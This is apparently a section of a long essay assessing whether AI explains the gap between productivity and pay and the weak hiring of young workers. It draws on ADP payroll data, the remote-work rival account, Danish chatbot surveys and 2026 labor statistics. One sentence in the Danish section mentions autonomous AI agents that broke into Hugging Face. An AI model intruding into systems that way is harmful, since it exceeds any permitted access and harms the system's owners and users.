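*Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (Bivens and Mishel, 2015) found that American productivity grew 1.33 percent a year between 1973 and 2014, while the median worker's hourly pay, including benefits, grew 0.20 percent a year. Over those 41 years, productivity rose about 72 percent and pay about 9 percent. Bivens and Mishel worked for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions, and other economists have argued for ways of measuring productivity and pay that show a smaller gap.

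An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Before adjusting for inflation, output per hour rises to 5.1 times its starting value. The prices of everything the economy produces triple, but the prices of what households buy rise to 3.4 times their starting level, because household spending includes more rent and less machinery. The median wage rises to 3.74 times its starting value, or 4.08 times with benefits such as health insurance. Average pay with benefits, which includes executives' pay, rises to 4.8 times.

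| Measure | Calculation | Growth after inflation | Gap to productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 5.1 / 3.0 | 70% | – |
| Median wage, consumer prices | 3.74 / 3.4 | 10% | 60 points |
| Median pay with benefits, consumer prices | 4.08 / 3.4 | 20% | 50 points |
| Median pay with benefits, output prices | 4.08 / 3.0 | 36% | 34 points |
| Average pay with benefits, output prices | 4.8 / 3.0 | 60% | 10 points |

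The gap shrinks from 60 points to 10, although every row describes the same economy. Consumer prices are right for judging how well a worker can live, and output prices are right for judging whether employers pay workers in line with what they produce. The difference between the last two rows comes from inequality among workers. The remaining 10 points went to business owners.

Dietterich and Horvitz compared output per person with the median wage, which leaves out benefits, so the gap between output and pay looks large. Stricter measures narrow the gap for the median American worker but do not close it.

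### Automation, but mostly not AI

Some of the strongest evidence that automation held down pay comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and estimated the share of each group's work that machines took over between 1980 and 2016. If a group earned half its wages in car factories, and machines took over a fifth of its tasks there, it would have lost a tenth of its work to automation.

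Groups of workers that lost more of their work to automation had slower wage growth, and this pattern accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in pay between groups in the United States. That percentage does not apply to the gap between productivity and the median wage, which also depends on inequality within each group and on how much of the economy's income goes to owners.

The machines were mainly industrial robots, other specialized equipment and specialized software. A typical welding robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, and payroll software applies fixed rules, so neither learns from data. Neural networks became commercially important only after about 2012, and most of the gap had opened by then.

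The two AAAI leaders used the term AI broadly in their article, applying it to the route-finding algorithm in GPS devices. By that standard, some scheduling and logistics software of the 1990s would also qualify. This broad usage makes their claim harder to refute, but they gave no estimate of how much such programs had affected pay.

There are other possible explanations besides automation. Many American factory workers lost their jobs because of imports from China after 2001. Union membership fell from 20 percent of employees in 1983 to about 10 percent in 2024, which weakened workers' bargaining power. Some large companies gained enough market power to raise prices or hold down wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo still found a link between automation and wages after accounting for market power and the decline of unions. The causes are hard to separate completely, because a company facing competition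 from imports may install robots, and a weak union may be unable to stop it.

Stansbury and Summers (2017) tested the technological explanation differently in *Productivity and Pay*. If technology drives the gap, typical workers should fall behind fastest when productivity grows fastest. Between 1973 and 2016, however, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 extra point of growth in median pay, which suggests that something other than productivity growth was holding pay down.

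But this test could miss some automation. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a machine that is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces can hurt the worker badly while adding little to productivity, so productivity can grow slowly even during a period of heavy automation. Overall, automation probably contributed to the gap, but the evidence does not support Dietterich and Horvitz's description of that automation as "AI-based".

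### Labor's share of income

Dietterich's worry about a few owners is closer to the last row of the table. Economists track it with labor's share of income, the part of the value businesses produce that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The share stays constant if average pay grows as fast as productivity when both are adjusted for inflation with the same price index. In the invented example, it falls by about 6 percent (1 − 1.60/1.70), for example from 64 percent of income to 60 percent.

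According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labor's share in American businesses outside farming fell from 63.3 percent in 2000 to 56.7 percent in 2016. An early estimate for the third quarter of 2025 put it at about 54 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau revises these figures, so comparisons between releases are approximate, but roughly two-thirds of the fall since 2000 had happened by 2016, before language models were commercially important.

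The continued decline fits Dietterich's worry but does not show that AI caused it. Labor's share can fall in a single quarter because output jumps while wages, which employers usually change once a year, stay the same. The share also does not measure how many people own capital. Pension savers as well as billionaires receive income from capital, and the salaries of highly paid AI engineers count as labor income.

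### The payroll study of young workers

The best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI concerns workers aged 22 to 25. It comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American employees. The study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the book that Dietterich and Horvitz cited in 2015.

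An exposed occupation is a job in which current AI could do a large share of the tasks. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, mainly using ratings of each job's tasks produced with OpenAI's GPT-4. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent. In the other three groups, it rose about 10 percent. If exposed jobs had kept pace, 100 young workers would have become 110, but there were only 89:

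1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19 percent

This comparison removes anything that affects all young workers equally, such as a general reluctance to hire beginners. A slump in demand for software or customer service should affect experienced workers too, but their employment showed no comparable gap between more and less exposed jobs.

About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Employers also hired fewer young workers into the exposed jobs, but the rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs fell. The shortfall had little effect on total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 were less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so the missing jobs were at most about 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations grew 4 percent, compared with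 6 percent in the whole sample.

The study's headline figure has changed with each version. The first version, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 percent, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised it to 16 percent that November. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms. The 19 percent is a simple comparison without that adjustment, so it is not directly comparable with them. By the same simple measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months.

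One finding points to AI in particular. Anthropic classifies some Claude conversations as automation, where the model does a task for the user, and others as collaboration, where the user works with the model. The decline for young workers was steepest in occupations with a high share of automation, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly collaborated with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks more easily than knowledge picked up on the job, which would explain why beginners suffer more.

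### How much of the gap survives closer inspection

People in exposed jobs tend to be better educated, can often work from home, and may depend on industries that suffered when interest rates rose in 2022. The researchers therefore adjusted for each of these differences in turn when they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The ranges in the table are calculated from the study's standard errors.

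| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 points | −25.1 to −9.5 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 points | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | −19.5 to +1.3 |
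| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees | −8.0 points | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the difference in these data. Education explains about half, and the rest is not statistically significant at the usual level. If young graduates fared badly for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the estimate adjusted for education is the better one. But AI may hurt graduates because it does the work that colleges prepare them for. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

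The timing is also hard to interpret. Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs up to mid-2020, as office workers kept their jobs in the pandemic. It has fallen about 30 points since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier rise, and that this reversal was complete by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterward and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

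A more serious problem is that ADP's customers may not represent the country. They are larger than average, and the sample has more exposed jobs than the economy as a whole. ADP's records show a difference of 13.2 points between the most and least exposed jobs from 2022 to 2024. The American Community Survey, a large government household survey, shows a difference of only 2.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

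The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the difference is 23.1 points in ADP's data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explains some of the discrepancy. Young people who can't find work at a bank or a software company may also be taking office jobs in hospitals and schools. If so, the payroll data show a real change in some industries but exaggerate the loss for young people overall.

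Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Their paper's title compares young workers to the canaries that miners once carried to warn of gas.

### Is remote work to blame?

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers have mistaken the effect of working from home for the effect of AI. They analyzed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires who were junior workers fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level (Fortune, 2026).

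Remote work could plausibly have this effect. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder at a distance. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3 percent more feedback on their work, and younger staff benefited most. If training a beginner takes longer and costs more, a company has reason to hire someone experienced.

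The difficulty is that AI and remote work affect mostly the same jobs. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. When researchers leave one of two related causes out of the analysis, the other gets credit for part of its effect. If both measures are on the same scale, the result is roughly

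estimated effect of AI = true effect of AI + 0.77 × true effect of remote work

If AI had no effect and remote work reduced the junior share by 5 points, a study of AI alone would still report a drop of about 3.9 points. Lambert and Schindler found drops of 4 to 5 points for each cause when they examined it separately. When they examined both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

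The joint analysis depends on occupations that are exposed to AI or suited to remote work, but not both. AI can affect the work of bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks, who mostly can't work from home. Family therapists can work remotely, but AI can do relatively little of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, whether or not the work could be done from home. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as their data allowed, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

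This conflict may come from differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and judged who was junior partly from job titles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and workers' ages. Neither approach is clearly better. A 24-year-old can hold a senior title at a small company, and many people, especially outside office work, never post a résumé.

The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. AI can't have caused the beginning of the decline. The timing is also a problem for the remote work explanation. Remote work spread in 2020, but junior hiring held up for about two more years, although the hiring boom after the lockdowns may have hidden its effect. Deming's title suggests that the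 two causes could also work together, because once companies had divided office work into tasks that people could do from anywhere, those tasks were easier to give to a machine.

An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supports the remote-work explanation. The bank found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

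### Danish employers that adopted chatbots and those that did not

A weakness of the exposure studies is that they measure what AI could do in a job, not whether an employer uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead asked workers directly, surveying about 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. Each worked in one of 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, customer support, accounting and teaching. The researchers then linked the answers to government records of each person's pay and hours.

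They compared how earnings changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for people who used chatbots and similar people who did not. They found no difference and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), reported average time savings of only 3 percent, which would have little effect on pay.

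Employment of young workers in several exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell about equally at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and at those that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated the most that chatbots could have contributed to the decline. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged them, and the data ruled out that chatbots had lowered the young share of employment there by more than a third of a percentage point. Across all workplaces, that is at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, while the actual decline was about 0.6 points. Chatbots at these workplaces could therefore explain less than a quarter of it.

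This is stronger evidence than a comparison of occupations, but it can miss some of AI's effect on jobs. An employer who expects AI to do a job next year may stop hiring before buying any software. If employers with and without chatbots both held back, comparing them would not reveal the drop in hiring. A company that adopts AI early can also take business from a slower competitor, which then cuts jobs.

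The more important limit is that the records end in December 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions to a chatbot. Agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, came later. The American gap for young workers also widened after the records end, so the Danish and American results contradict each other less than they seem to.

The Danish data do show people using AI to change jobs. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often in IT support or office work. The earnings of users who switched rose 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes' earnings, but there were too few switchers to affect the average. Ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to look for better jobs, but the users' employment patterns had not differed in this way before ChatGPT appeared, which makes that explanation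 less likely.

### The American labor market in late 2026

General statistics show no large rise in unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month but had added an average of 70,000 a month over the year, compared with 9,700 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024.

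The unemployment rate can make the job market look stronger than it is, because people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that 178,000 people left the workforce in November. But the slow hiring is also less alarming than it looks, because reduced immigration and the retirement of baby boomers mean that the economy needs far fewer new jobs than it used to. Some economists think unemployment could stay level with almost no new jobs.

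AI has also created jobs, though not in the occupations it threatens. Factories added 101,000 jobs between January and October 2026 and construction firms added 95,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Part of the growth came from building data centers, on which companies were spending at a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Many of these jobs will end when the data centers are finished.

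Young graduates are worse off than the average worker. Their unemployment rate was 5.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and 42 percent of those with jobs were underemployed, meaning their work does not usually require a degree. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) takes both figures from the New York Fed. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) notes that the gap between recent graduates and all graduates seems to be widening, but finds no "job apocalypse". Employers surveyed in the spring planned to hire 5.6 percent more graduates from the class of 2026 than from the previous one.

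The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the main cause of the weak job market for young workers. Over three years, unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This is a good argument against AI as the only cause, but AI could still have had a smaller effect on graduates, on top of whatever has hurt all young workers.

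There is no clear sign that AI has affected pay either. Average hourly wages rose 3 percent in the year to November 2026, the smallest increase in almost six years. Inflation was above 2 percent, so workers' buying power rose less than 1 percent. In the payroll data, however, base salaries grew at about the same rate in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Base salaries exclude bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations, so the researchers could have missed some of the change in pay.

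### The jobs people expected to lose

Dietterich and Horvitz did not name any occupations. The best-known forecast of the time, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. The table compares some of those probabilities with the rankings Lambert and Schindler used for exposure to generative AI, which produces text and images.

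| Occupation | Probability given in 2013 | Exposure to generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | 89% | Near the top |
| Construction laborers | 88% | Near the bottom |
| Janitors | 66% | Near the bottom |
| Electricians | 15% | Near the bottom |
| Management consultants | 13% | Near the top |
| Software developers | 4% | Near the top |

Frey and Osborne expected creative and social skills to protect workers, along with the ability to handle objects in cramped or untidy places. They were largely right about handling objects. They gave taxi drivers' jobs an 89 percent chance of being automatable, but robotaxis still number only in the thousands. Their main mistake was to assume that writing software took a kind of creativity that computers would lack. Researchers now cite software development and customer service most often when they describe young workers' losses.

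The forecast was partly right. Frey and Osborne also rated bookkeeping clerks and bank tellers as very likely to be automated, and both jobs rank high for exposure today. Neither the forecast nor today's rankings show that anyone has lost a job. They measure what machines could do, just as the tests of altered stop signs measured what attackers could do. Employers have their own reasons for automating a job or not.

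More surprisingly, the effects since 2022 have differed mainly between beginners and experienced people doing the same job, whereas Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. This could eventually hurt employers of experienced workers too, since future experts can only come from today's beginners. The Polish colonoscopy study raised the related possibility that people lose skills they already have when AI does part of the work.

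### Verdict on pay and jobs

The gap between output and pay that Dietterich and Horvitz described was real, but it was already decades old. They were wrong to attribute it to AI, unless the term covers almost any software. Automation did widen pay differences between groups of workers, but economists still disagree about how much it contributed to the gap between output and pay, compared with trade, weaker unions and market power.

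Their worry about jobs has so far come true for at most one group. Americans in their early twenties are finding fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI, at least at firms like ADP's customers. The shortfall is 19 percent relative to young people in other jobs, or about half that after adjusting for education. AI probably explains part of it, since the losses are greatest where people use AI to do whole tasks. But the decline began before ChatGPT, remote work may account for much of it, and Danish employers that adopted chatbots cut no more young workers than those that did not. Labor's share of income has continued to fall, as Dietterich feared, though most of the fall since 2000 happened too early for AI to have caused it.

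Nobody can judge the remedy, because the two men asked for policies to share the gains without proposing any.
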